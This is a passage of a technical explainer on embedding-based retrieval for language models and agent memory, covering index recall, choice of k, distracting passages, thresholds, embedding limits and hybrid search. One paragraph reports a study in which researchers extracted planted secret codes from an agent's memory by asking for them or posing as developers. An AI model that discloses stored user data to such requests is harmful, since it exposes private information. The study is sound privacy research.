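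Compression can also make searches faster. Jääsaari and colleagues compared 22 index implementations on datasets that included MiniLM embeddings of 677,305 texts from Yahoo. The best graph and clustering methods all used some form of compression. Douze and colleagues, who develop FAISS, found it 1.5 to 4 times faster than ScaNN, a rival library from Google, on 10 million image vectors. They used a slightly modified version of the standard test.

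### When the index hides a text

A text that the index misses never reaches the model, just like one that ranks too low. The search usually still returns k results with plausible scores, and neither the program nor the model gets a warning.

Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, tested how much such misses affect answers. The experiment used MiniLM embeddings of five text collections and gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, ten passages per question. To simulate a poor index, it replaced up to six of the ten nearest passages with those ranked just below the top ten. On the three collections that came with human-written answers, a language model's grades for Llama's answers changed by less than 1%, and the similarity of Llama's answers to the human ones varied by up to 5.1%. Dimitropoulos concludes that index recall overstates the damage and proposes measuring how much farther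 away the returned texts are than the true nearest ones.

The result is reassuring for large collections where several passages support the same answer. It is weaker evidence about a real index, because the replacements were always the next-best passages, whereas an IVF index can miss a whole cell and return much weaker matches instead. The grades also stayed close to 9 out of 10, so the grading may have missed small losses.

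In the rent store, the effect of a miss depends on which note the index misses, because some facts appear in several notes and others in only one. With k = 3, an index that misses note A returns B, C and D. Recall falls to 2/3, but the prompt now contains both the amount and the due date. With k = 4, an index that misses note D returns the restaurant note instead. Recall is higher, at 3/4, but the prompt no longer contains the due date.

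Average recall can hide how unevenly this loss is spread across queries. An average index recall of 95% may mean that every query misses 5% of the texts it should return, or that a few queries miss all of them and the rest miss none. Dimitropoulos cites a case study in which RAG systems with similar average recall gave answers of noticeably different quality.

A tester can find out how many texts the index misses by comparing it with exact search. The tester puts the same vectors into a flat index, runs a few hundred real questions through both indexes and calculates how much the results overlap for each question. The questions with the least overlap deserve more attention than the average overlap does. If the index misses too many texts, the tester raises nprobe or efSearch and tries again. The tester also repeats the comparison as the store grows. At the speed that Huang and colleagues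 measured, 200 exact searches of a million vectors would take under a minute. The test should use real questions because they can differ from the stored texts in length and form. Jääsaari and colleagues found that general-purpose indexes perform much worse when queries come from a different distribution than the stored vectors.

This comparison also shows why a text is missing from the results. If exact search finds the text, the index settings caused the miss. If exact search misses it too, the text's similarity to the query is too low to rank in the top k, so no index setting will help.

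### A store of a few thousand notes

A personal memory store rarely needs these shortcuts. Five thousand notes take up 7.7 MB, and an exact search takes 1.9 million multiplications. At the rate in Huang and colleagues' test, this would take about 1.3 milliseconds, probably less than MiniLM takes to embed the question. Douze and colleagues say shortcuts become important at around 10,000 vectors. RAPIDS's *Brute-force*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's search library, recommends exact search for a few thousand to a few million vectors when the results have to be exact.

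The same page also gives a reason to prefer exact search when a program filters the notes, for instance by user or date. If the filter excludes 90% to 95% of the store, an IVF index may find few or no permitted notes in the cells it searches. A service that holds millions of memories for thousands of people can select one person's notes first, then run an exact search on just those.

A flat index also makes the store easier to change. A new note becomes searchable as soon as the program adds it, with no cells or codes to train. Deleting notes requires some care, because a flat index numbers its vectors by position. If the program removes note B, notes C, D and E each move up one place. Note D, with the due date, is now third, so when the search finds note D, a table that still uses the old positions will return note C, with the amount. Wrapping the index in IndexIDMap, another FAISS component,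 prevents this by giving each note a permanent id.

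## How many results should the model be given, and in what order?

Even an exact index returns only as many texts as the program requests, so someone has to choose that number, k. In the rent example, k = 3 leaves out the due date, k = 4 includes it, and k = 5 adds only the restaurant. Recall can't fall as k grows, because the top five results include the top four. But a longer prompt takes more computation to process and gives the model more text that could mislead it.

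### How much evidence a larger k adds

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. They cut 609 articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked the chunks by cosine similarity to each question. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

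They then gave three commercial models the top k chunks for 50 of the questions. For the last row of the table, the models instead received the full text of every article containing a needed fact, plus 20 other articles.

| k | Questions with all facts in the prompt | GPT-5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | Gemini 3 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
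| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| Full articles | 100% | 82% | 68% | 80% |

Each of the 50 questions counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But every model gained at least 20 points between k = 4 and k = 200, so missing evidence lowered their accuracy more than the extra text did. GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly at k = 4, although only 14% of the prompts contained every fact needed. It must have answered many questions from part of the evidence, from its training or by luck.

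The gain disappeared when the models also had to cite every line that supported their answer. GPT-5 did this for 34% of the questions at k = 4 and 22% at k = 200. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of lines a model has to choose from in a long prompt. The scoring probably exaggerates the decline. At k = 4, the prompt contained all the facts for only 14% of the questions, yet GPT-5 got full marks on 34%, so a model could apparently get full marks without citing the facts that retrieval had missed.

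A smaller k works better for questions that need only one passage, especially with a good retriever. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that accuracy was highest with one or two documents from its own retriever, and with about three from ColBERT, another embedding method. With BM25, a weaker method that matches keywords, accuracy was still rising at five. Extra documents give the model more chances to find the answer when the top one lacks it, but they only dilute an answer that the top one already contains.

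The best k also depends on the language model. *DeepV* (Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues, 2025) used MiniLM and FAISS to retrieve examples for models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. When two small models with 7 billion parameters each were given three examples instead of one, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose by about 9 percentage points. GPT-4o did about as well with one example as with three.

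A large k can also make small models perform worse. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), a small local model's answers followed the retrieved text less closely once k exceeded 10. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), performance levelled off at k = 10, then fell sharply on two tests, of science and mathematics, because the model began to return blank answers. The blank answers came from a failure to handle long prompts, which another model might not share.

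Sometimes the best k is zero. In *EAR* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 83.0% on multiple-choice questions without any retrieved chunks, and no retrieval setting beat that. The chunks came to about 671 words at k = 3 and 1,776 at k = 8. Zero can't be the best k when the question asks for a private fact, such as the rent.

### Passages on the right topic without the answer

Top-k returns k texts even when nothing in the store is relevant. Suppose the user asks, "When is my dentist appointment?", and its arrow points at 150 degrees. With k = 3, the prompt contains the restaurant note (similarity 0.174) and notes C and B (−0.588 and −0.616). A model will probably detect that none of these notes concerns a dentist.

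The question "What is my landlord's phone number?" is more dangerous. If its arrow points at 5 degrees, notes A, B and C score 0.966, 0.956 and 0.946, higher than for the question about the rent. They are on the right topic, but none contains the number. If one of them mentioned the letting agent's phone number, a model might well give that number instead.

Researchers call such texts distracting passages. *The Power of Noise* (2024) separated them from random passages on unrelated subjects and found that only the distracting ones reduced accuracy. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced this two-way division with a score. They showed a model a question q and a passage p without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

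DE = 1 − p("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

They called a passage hard if its score was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from a standard test. With only the correct passage in the prompt, the models answered 79% to 84% of the questions correctly. Adding a weak distracting passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points.

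One question asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a popular misconception about where the song featured. The smallest Falcon model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Better retrieval doesn't remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that among passages without the answer, those ranked higher were more distracting. After reranking with a cross-encoder, the passages without the answer that remained near the top were even more distracting, presumably because a passage that two ranking models wrongly score as relevant is more likely to mislead the language model too. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports at least one hard distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of questions.

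Both experiments used models from before mid-2025, none larger than 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 and the other commercial models improved steadily up to k = 200, which suggests that newer models are less affected by distracting passages, though that experiment didn't measure how distracting the extra chunks were. Training can also help, as Amiraz and colleagues found when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts full of hard distracting passages. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer and the model had to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results.

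### What a larger k exposes in an agent's memory

When the store holds an agent's memories of its user, a larger k also exposes more private text to anyone who can question the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured both this risk and the benefit of a larger k. They planted three made-up secret codes in each of 500 chat histories. MiniLM retrieved the k most similar memories, and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote the answers. The researchers asked ordinary questions that required remembering the user. They also tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered, and posing as developers who wanted a data dump.

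When the store held the user's messages word for word, raising k from 1 to 6 increased the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 0.46 to 0.66, but it also increased the share of codes the agent revealed from 0.47 to about 0.90. At k = 3, the agent answered about 0.60 of the questions correctly and revealed about 0.83 of the codes, so no setting gave good recall with little leakage.

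Having a language model first reduce each conversation to key facts lowered leakage from 0.73 to 0.29 and correct answers only from 0.57 to 0.52, averaged over the three values of k. Leakage also stopped rising with k, because a code missing from the summaries can't reach the prompt however many summaries the system retrieves. But a summary is more likely to include a salary or a diagnosis than a random code, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are less realistic than the personal facts that users want to delete.

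### Letting the scores decide

Instead of fixing k, a program can decide for each query how many of the ranked texts to keep. The simplest rule keeps only texts with a minimum similarity t:

keep d if cos(q, d) ≥ t

With t = 0.55, the dentist question retrieves nothing, and the program can tell the model that the store has no match. For the rent question, the rule removes only the restaurant. It doesn't help with the landlord's phone number, because the rent notes score far above 0.55.

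A program can also stop where the scores drop sharply. Ibnat and colleagues combine both rules. Their system takes the ten best matches, discards any that score below 0.55 and keeps the best two of the rest. It then moves down the list, where sᵢ is the score of the text at rank i, and stops before that text if

sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ > 1.5 × (sᵢ₋₂ − sᵢ₋₁)

In words, it stops when a drop is more than 1.5 times the one before. It also stops after five texts.

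If the similarities are used as scores for the rent question, the drops from A to B, B to C and C to D are 0.013, 0.013 and 0.095. The program keeps note C because its drop is no larger than the one before. It stops before note D, where the drop is about seven times the previous one, and so leaves the due date out of the prompt. The sharp drop falls between two facts the answer needs rather than between relevant and irrelevant notes. Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* that rules based on gaps often miss the second piece of evidence in questions that need several.

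Repeated texts cause a different failure. If the user had saved note A twice, the first drop would be zero, and so would 1.5 times that drop. Any further drop would exceed it, so the prompt would contain the same note twice and nothing else. In Ibnat and colleagues' tests, the combined rule did about as well as always supplying one example, so there is little evidence that it improves answers.

They tuned both 0.55 and 1.5 for their own system. The minimum wouldn't carry over to another embedding model, because training doesn't fix how high similarities are overall. In MiniLM's contrastive loss, adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, so the loss doesn't change. The loss depends on how a matching text scores relative to the others, not on whether it scores above a particular value.

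Suppose a second model turned every similarity s into 0.6 + 0.4s. The order of the notes would stay the same, but the restaurant note would score 0.737 and pass the minimum of 0.55. If a third model halved every similarity, even note A would score only 0.470, and the rent question would retrieve nothing. A copied minimum can be wrong even with the same model. The 0.55 in *DeepV* applies to a relevance score that the software calculates from FAISS distances, and a score of 0.55 need not correspond to a cosine of 0.55.

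The factor of 1.5 would still work after both of these changes, because stretching all the scores equally doesn't change the ratio of two drops. Real models differ in less regular ways, and Song and colleagues say gap rules are sensitive to how the scores are scaled. They also point out that scores vary between queries and collections, so even with one model, a single minimum can be too strict for one question and too loose for another.

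Their own method rescales each ranked list so that the best score is 1 and the worst is 0. It looks for a bend in the curve of scores, then tests positions near the bend to find where the remaining scores start to look like noise. On three sets of questions, they report a combined measure of precision and recall within 2% to 3% of what the best possible cut-off would achieve. This figure depends on their labelling, which counted a passage as relevant if it contained the answer word for word, so a passage that supplied only an intermediate step could count as noise. The test also needs at least five remaining scores, so it is unsuitable for a store as small as the rent notes.

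Another option is to limit the length of the prompt. *MEMONDEMAND* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches short summaries of company records, then loads the full text of the best matches until it reaches a token budget. This used 70.2% fewer input tokens than working with the full records throughout. A budget keeps the cost predictable, but irrelevant records can still fill the space.

### Does the order in the prompt matter?

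After choosing the texts, the program has to put them in order. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used a relevant passage best when it was at the beginning or end of the prompt and often missed it in the middle. Many developers concluded that the best results should go at the beginning and end.

Cuconasu and colleagues first reproduced the effect under controlled conditions by placing one relevant passage among four weak distracting ones and moving it through the five positions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 80.8% of the questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, about 79% when it came second or third, and 82.7% when it came last, nearest the question. Hard distracting passages also had more influence at the ends than in the middle.

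Cuconasu and colleagues then used the top five passages from a real search, which could include several relevant passages or none. They compared ranked, reversed and random order with two arrangements designed around the model's preferred positions. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across all five orders. Qwen varied more, from 68.5% in ranked order to 71.7% in the best arrangement. No order differed significantly from a random one for any of the four models tested. The researchers explain that relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so moving the highest-ranked passages to a preferred position moves the worst distractions there too.

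Position may matter more in longer lists. *BERAG* (2026) placed the correct document at different points in a list of 20 for 256 questions about images. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the document was between ranks 5 and 12. The newer Qwen3-VL did better overall but was still clearly more accurate when the document was in the top four. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) also found that models did worse when the key document was in the middle, whether the input was text, images or both. With images, GPT-4o was 11% more accurate when the key document came at the end than in the middle.

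These tests move a single correct document around, so they share the limitation Cuconasu and colleagues identified. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* used real search results and found no benefit from putting the best of 100 passages at the two ends. Ranked order is therefore a reasonable default for a few notes, and it also suits models that favour the top of a long list.

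### Giving the model everything instead

If accuracy keeps rising up to k = 200, a simpler option may be to skip retrieval and give the model whole documents. In the news experiment, prompts with full articles averaged about 58,000 tokens. GPT-5 answered 82% of the questions correctly with the full articles and 60% with the top ten chunks, which contain at most 2,560 tokens in total. At k = 200, the retrieved text was almost as long as the articles. The gap shrank to 4 points for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, and it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

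This comparison favours the long prompts, because Banerjee and colleagues made sure those prompts contained every article with a needed fact, while retrieval had to find the facts among all 609 articles. Someone with a store of that size couldn't assemble such a prompt without already knowing where the answer was.

A second experiment gave both methods the same material, 11 research papers per question. The questions identified the right paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. The model received either all 11 papers or the three best-matching paragraphs. On the 38 questions that had an answer, a language model graded the results from 0 to 1:

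| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

All five models scored highest with the long prompt, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 over the better retrieval result, or two to five questions. Adding titles and abstracts helped four of the models, which suggests that retrieval did worse partly because the paragraphs didn't show which paper they came from. Retrieval also supplied only three paragraphs, and a larger k might have narrowed the gap. As the first section reported, retrieval worked at least as well as a long prompt for recalling facts from patients' records.

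When a needed text ranks very low, k must be very large to include it, which makes the prompt long. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts in texts of up to a million characters. In one pair, the facts are that a character is vegan and that brandade is a dish made with salted cod, and the question is who can't eat brandade. In the longest text, the prompt had to include the 920 highest-ranking lines, about 217,000 characters, to contain both facts of a pair. The line about the vegan mentions neither brandade nor fish, so its similarity to the question is probably low.

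## Why does similarity search sometimes pick the wrong text?

Similarity search can pick the wrong text even when nobody has tampered with the store. A relevant text can miss the top k even when the index works perfectly and k is large. Embedding models respond to features unrelated to whether a text answers the question, such as its length or how it spells a name. Using a single vector per text also limits which combinations of texts a query can return, and two notes that contradict each other can have nearly the same embedding.

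### Preferences unrelated to the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured such preferences with pairs of documents that differed in one respect. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as Gonesse being the sister city of Leonessa. They turned each fact into a question with a template. Because they knew which sentence contained the answer, they could move or replace that sentence, or cut the text around it. Each test used 250 questions and six embedding models.

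In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer, so neither deserved a higher score. The models still favoured:

- the answer sentence alone over the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- a document with the answer sentence at the start over one with it further down
- a document that repeated the name from the question over one that mentioned it once
- a document that spelled the name as the question did ("US" and "US") over one with another form ("United States").

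A fifth test compared a document that contained the answer with one that mentioned the right name but lacked the answer. Most of the models scored the document with the answer higher, but often by a smaller margin than they favoured short or early text. The original version of Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions, scored the document without the answer higher.

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short texts to compressing each document into one vector, which lets the other sentences dilute the one that matters. They didn't test MiniLM, but it also compresses each text into one vector, and combining two notes in the rent store had the same effect. Four of the six models they tested use the output vector of the marker at the start of the text, while the two versions of Contriever average all the output vectors, as MiniLM does. The fine-tuned Contriever had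 one of the strongest preferences for early text, so averaging doesn't prevent that preference.

The tests measured how consistently a feature raised the score, not how often it kept a text out of the top k. The researchers also examined 60 real retrieval failures, some of which had several causes. Long documents played a part in 55% of them, missing answers in 32% and different spellings in 18%. Position played a part in only 3%, despite its strong effect in the controlled test.

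### When several preferences combine

In the last test, Fayyaz and colleagues compared a document that fit these preferences but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. The first repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence about it. The second surrounded the answer with eight sentences from an unrelated article. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document gave the title three times and reported mixed reviews, while the second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town.

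The six models ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of the pairs. ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B, which need more compute, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%.

This test is close to a worst case, because few real documents contain a fact surrounded by text about something else. The closest real example is a chunk that starts on one topic and ends on another. The test also compares only how two documents rank. With k = 2, the model would have received both, so it misses the answer only when misleading documents fill all k places.

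The researchers then gave the documents to GPT-4o, which answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document containing the answer. With the misleading document, its accuracy was about the same as with no document, or slightly lower, because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. The paper's abstract reports a 34% drop compared with giving no document, but that figure seems to come from a third version of the document, which also stated a false answer. Someone could write such a document on purpose, but an outdated note can have the same effect.

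### How many sets of texts can a query return?

A store of n texts contains C(n, k) sets of k texts, and a question might need any of them. The five rent notes form 10 pairs. In the two-dimensional example, the notes lie on a circle in the order D, A, B, C, E. With k = 2, a query returns the two notes closest to it in angle, which are always neighbours on the circle. Queries can therefore return only five of the 10 pairs: D and A, A and B, B and C, C and E, and E and D.

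A query at −7.5 degrees returns A and D, the amount and the due date. No query can return B and D, because A lies between them and is always closer to the query than one of them. Rearranging the notes changes which pairs are neighbours, but five points on a circle always have five neighbouring pairs. With 100 notes, queries could return 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

With more dimensions, a search that returns two notes can retrieve more of the possible pairs. If four notes lie on a circle, it can retrieve only four of their six pairs. In three dimensions, the notes can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where an edge connects every pair. A query pointing at the middle of an edge returns the two notes at its ends.

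Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general bound. They require every text in a set to score at least 2γ higher than every text outside it, where γ is the margin. If queries can return every set of k texts with this margin, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. To see why, take two different sets and the query for each. At least one text belongs only to the first set, and at least one only to the second. The two queries must rank these texts in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ, which forces the queries to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the volumes gives the bound.

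With a margin of 0.1 and k = 5, a store of 5,000 notes needs embeddings with at least 16 dimensions, far fewer than MiniLM's 384. A store of a million texts needs at least 52 dimensions for k = 10 and 425 for k = 100.

The bound is loose. For the five rent notes, it allows up to 11² = 121 sets, although only five of the ten pairs are possible on a circle. Weller and colleagues therefore looked for the practical limit by adjusting the vectors directly, without using any text or language model. For k = 2, they needed more than 18 dimensions to reach every pair of 100 texts, while the bound requires only 4. They fitted a curve to their results for 4 to 45 dimensions. Extending the curve to MiniLM's 384 dimensions gives a limit of about 219,000 texts, but 384 is far outside the range they measured.

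### A simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts that each list the things one person likes. Its 1,000 questions all take the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct answers. The answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's texts.

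| Method | Dimensions | Recall@2, 46 texts | Recall@100, 50,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per word piece | 83.5% | 54.8% |
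| BM25 (keywords) | one per word | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The first six methods use one vector per text, while ColBERT models keep one for every word piece. For each piece of the question, they find the most similar piece of the text, then add up these similarities. This is more precise, but note A would need 11 vectors instead of one.

Keyword search does well because the texts repeat the exact word in the question. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

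### Is the number of dimensions to blame?

The LIMIT results don't prove that the models had too few dimensions, because Weller and colleagues could place the 46 texts correctly in 12 dimensions when they adjusted the vectors directly. Training an embedding model on similar questions raised recall@10 on the full dataset to only 2.8%, while training it on the test questions themselves raised that figure to nearly 100%.

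Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether retrieval errors come from the stored vectors or the query vectors. They left the stored vectors unchanged and calculated, for each question, a query vector that ranked the right texts as high as possible. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT. Query vectors from real models rarely exceeded 50%, even after the models were trained on similar questions. Qwen3, trained on some of the LIMIT questions, had perfect recall on those but 6.8% on the rest. A ColBERT model trained the same way reached 99.8%.

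The 95% is an upper limit, because the calculation used the right answers. A vector of 768 or more numbers can be adjusted to single out almost any two texts, so the high figure doesn't show that a model could produce that vector from the question's wording. It does rule out the limits of the geometry as the cause of most failures.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows only in proportion to k log(n/k). That margin is about 1 / (2√k), or 0.05 for k = 100. So no number of dimensions could give every set of 100 texts the margin of 0.1 on which the 425-dimension requirement above is based.

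Representing each text with a single vector can limit similarity search. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed questions and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, but several small vectors per text would be enough. On ANDOR, a benchmark based on this construction, single-vector models did poorly and improved little with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. It is unclear how often ordinary questions reach this limit.

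For LIMIT itself, dilution is a more likely explanation. Each text lists dozens of likes, and a question is about only one of them. *Latent Terms* (2026), which reproduced the pattern of scores, describes the other likes as noise that crowds out the signal in a single vector. The same weakness makes embedding models favour short texts. In a store of personal notes, keeping one fact per note should therefore help more than switching to a model with longer vectors.

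### Notes that differ only in the answer

Agent memories often contain several statements about the same person or subject. In *Entity-Collision*, Deng (2026) tested this with 32 invented names and statements that a named person or project uses a certain service or tool, or prefers a certain setting. For each question, K statements shared the same name and wording but gave different answers, and Deng counted one as right. Keyword search can't distinguish them, so it ranks the right one first in 1/K of cases on average.

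Deng then scored the statements by giving equal weight to keyword score and MiniLM similarity. With K = 4 or more, this beat keywords alone for all five kinds of question, but with K = 2, adding MiniLM brought no clear improvement for questions about services or tools. The largest gain Deng highlights for services was 10.4 percentage points at K = 16. Chance at that K is 6.25%, so the right statement still came first in only about one case in six.

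Replacing MiniLM with a larger model may not improve results for every kind of memory. The larger BGE-large scored 8 to 14 points higher than MiniLM on questions about projects, but 2.7 to 11.7 points lower on tools and technical facts when there were four or more competing statements.

The question "What does X use for this?" doesn't indicate which of the K statements answering it is true. MiniLM probably beat chance because some answers fit the question's wording better than others, which may not help with real memories.

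Retrieval can fail for some names even without competing statements. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrieval models tend to miss texts about particular people, places or things, and that simple classifiers can predict which ones.

### Outdated notes

An outdated note and its correction are the K = 2 case. Suppose the rent rises and the user saves note F, "My rent is 1,520 a month." Only the digits differ from note A, so the two embeddings will be almost the same. If F's arrow points at 21 degrees, its similarity is 0.934, just below A's 0.940. With k = 3, the prompt contains A, F and B, so the model receives the old rent twice and the new rent once; with k = 1, it receives only the old rent. At 19 degrees, F would have ranked first with 0.946, but this two-degree difference is unrelated to which note is current.

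The ranking can't use the age of a note, because the embedding is computed from the text alone. Writing a date into the note helps the ranking only if the question mentions that date, and most people asking what their rent is don't mention one. If the model receives both the old and new notes, dates let it choose the later one, but it won't receive the new note if older versions fill the top k.

Deng also tested retrieval on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. A mix of keywords and MiniLM ranked a right conversation first for 88.5% of the 78 questions about facts that had changed, compared with 81.0% of all 500 questions. The score only measures whether a right conversation ranked first, so it doesn't show how often an outdated value would also have entered the prompt.

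### Adding keyword search

The usual way to correct an embedding ranking is to combine it with BM25, a keyword ranking from the 1990s. This combination is known as hybrid search. BM25 gives a text points for each word it shares with the query:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f (c₁ + 1) / (f + c₁ (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the text, |d| is the length of the text in words, and L is the average length in the store. The constants c₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(t) is larger for words that occur in fewer texts.

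The query to the original rent store contains two useful words, "rent" and "due", if we ignore common words such as "how" and "is". "Rent" occurs in four of the five notes, so a common version of idf gives it a weight of only 0.29. "Due" occurs in one note and has a weight of 1.39. Note D ("The rent is due on the 5th.") scores 1.63. Notes B, A and C, from shortest to longest, score 0.37, 0.30 and 0.28, and the restaurant note scores 0.

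These scores aren't comparable with cosine similarities, because BM25 has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of d in the list)

The sum runs over the ranked lists, and the constant c is usually 60. A text missing from a list gets nothing for it.

| Note | Rank by embedding | Rank by keywords | Fused score | Fused rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
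| A (amount) | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 | 1 |
| B (amount) | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 | 2 |
| D (due date) | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.03202 | 3 |
| C (amount) | 3 | 4 | 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.03150 | 4 |
| E (restaurant) | 5 | none | 1/65 = 0.01538 | 5 |

With k = 3, the prompt now contains both the amount and the due date, because the question happens to use the word "due". If the user had asked "How much is my rent and when do I pay it?", note C would have ranked first if the keyword search matched it on "pay", and note D would have been left out.

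Fusion can also push correct results down when one list is poor, as on a task like LIMIT, where only the keyword list is any good. A text that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.01653, so it ranks above a text that is first in one list but missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or 0.01639. A smaller c gives more weight to first places.

In Deng's tests, adding embedding similarity to keyword search helped with some questions and hurt with others. Deng combined the two rankings by a weighted sum of scores, not by rank fusion. On LongMemEval, this raised the share of correct first results by 24 to 32 points for questions that shared few words with the answer, but made no clear difference for questions that shared many. On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, weighting keyword and MiniLM scores equally lowered the share by 7.2 points for open-domain questions and 8.7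 points for adversarial ones.

When keyword search and MiniLM similarity search were combined on LoCoMo, the best fixed weighting used keyword search alone, which ranked the right result first for 53.9% of questions. Choosing the best weighting for each question in hindsight would have raised this to 65.7%, but Deng found no signal that could predict the right weighting in advance.

Embedding search can outperform keyword search. *Latent Terms* reports results for 15 search datasets, on which the embedding model Nomic averaged 0.521 and BM25, a keyword method, averaged 0.419. BM25 scored higher on only one dataset, by 0.667 to 0.298. A builder should therefore compare both methods, and their combination, on real questions.

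Hybrid search helps most when an embedding blurs an exact name, number or rare word. It helps much less with the other preferences, because BM25 shares most of them. BM25 matches words literally, favours short texts and rewards repetition, though each repeat adds less than the last. It doesn't favour early mentions, because it ignores where words occur. Outdated notes remain a problem, since notes A and F contain the same words apart from the amount.

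### Reranking with a cross-encoder

A second remedy is to fetch more candidates, perhaps 100 texts, and use a cross-encoder to choose the final k. A cross-encoder reads the question and a text together, so it can check whether the text answers the question, but it is too slow to run on the whole store.

In a similar test on LIMIT, Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, all 46 texts of the small version and all 1,000 questions in one prompt. It found both right texts for every question, while the best embedding model had a recall@2 of 54.3%. This shows how much a model can gain by reading question and text together, but the gain could differ for ordinary cross-encoders, which are far smaller and usually score one text at a time. Reimers and Gurevych's test on arguments is a closer comparison. In that test, the cross-encoder did better than the bi-encoder,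 mainly on an unfamiliar topic.

Recall still depends on the first search. On the full LIMIT dataset, Promptriever's top 100 contained 18.9% of the right texts, so even a perfect cross-encoder couldn't raise recall above that. If BM25 supplied the candidates, the maximum would be 93.6%. This is a reason to use the two remedies together, with hybrid search to find the candidates and a cross-encoder to rank them. Wikum and colleagues found that fetching up to 100 texts raised recall on all the benchmarks, but single-vector models still fell short of the maximum recall their stored vectors would allow.

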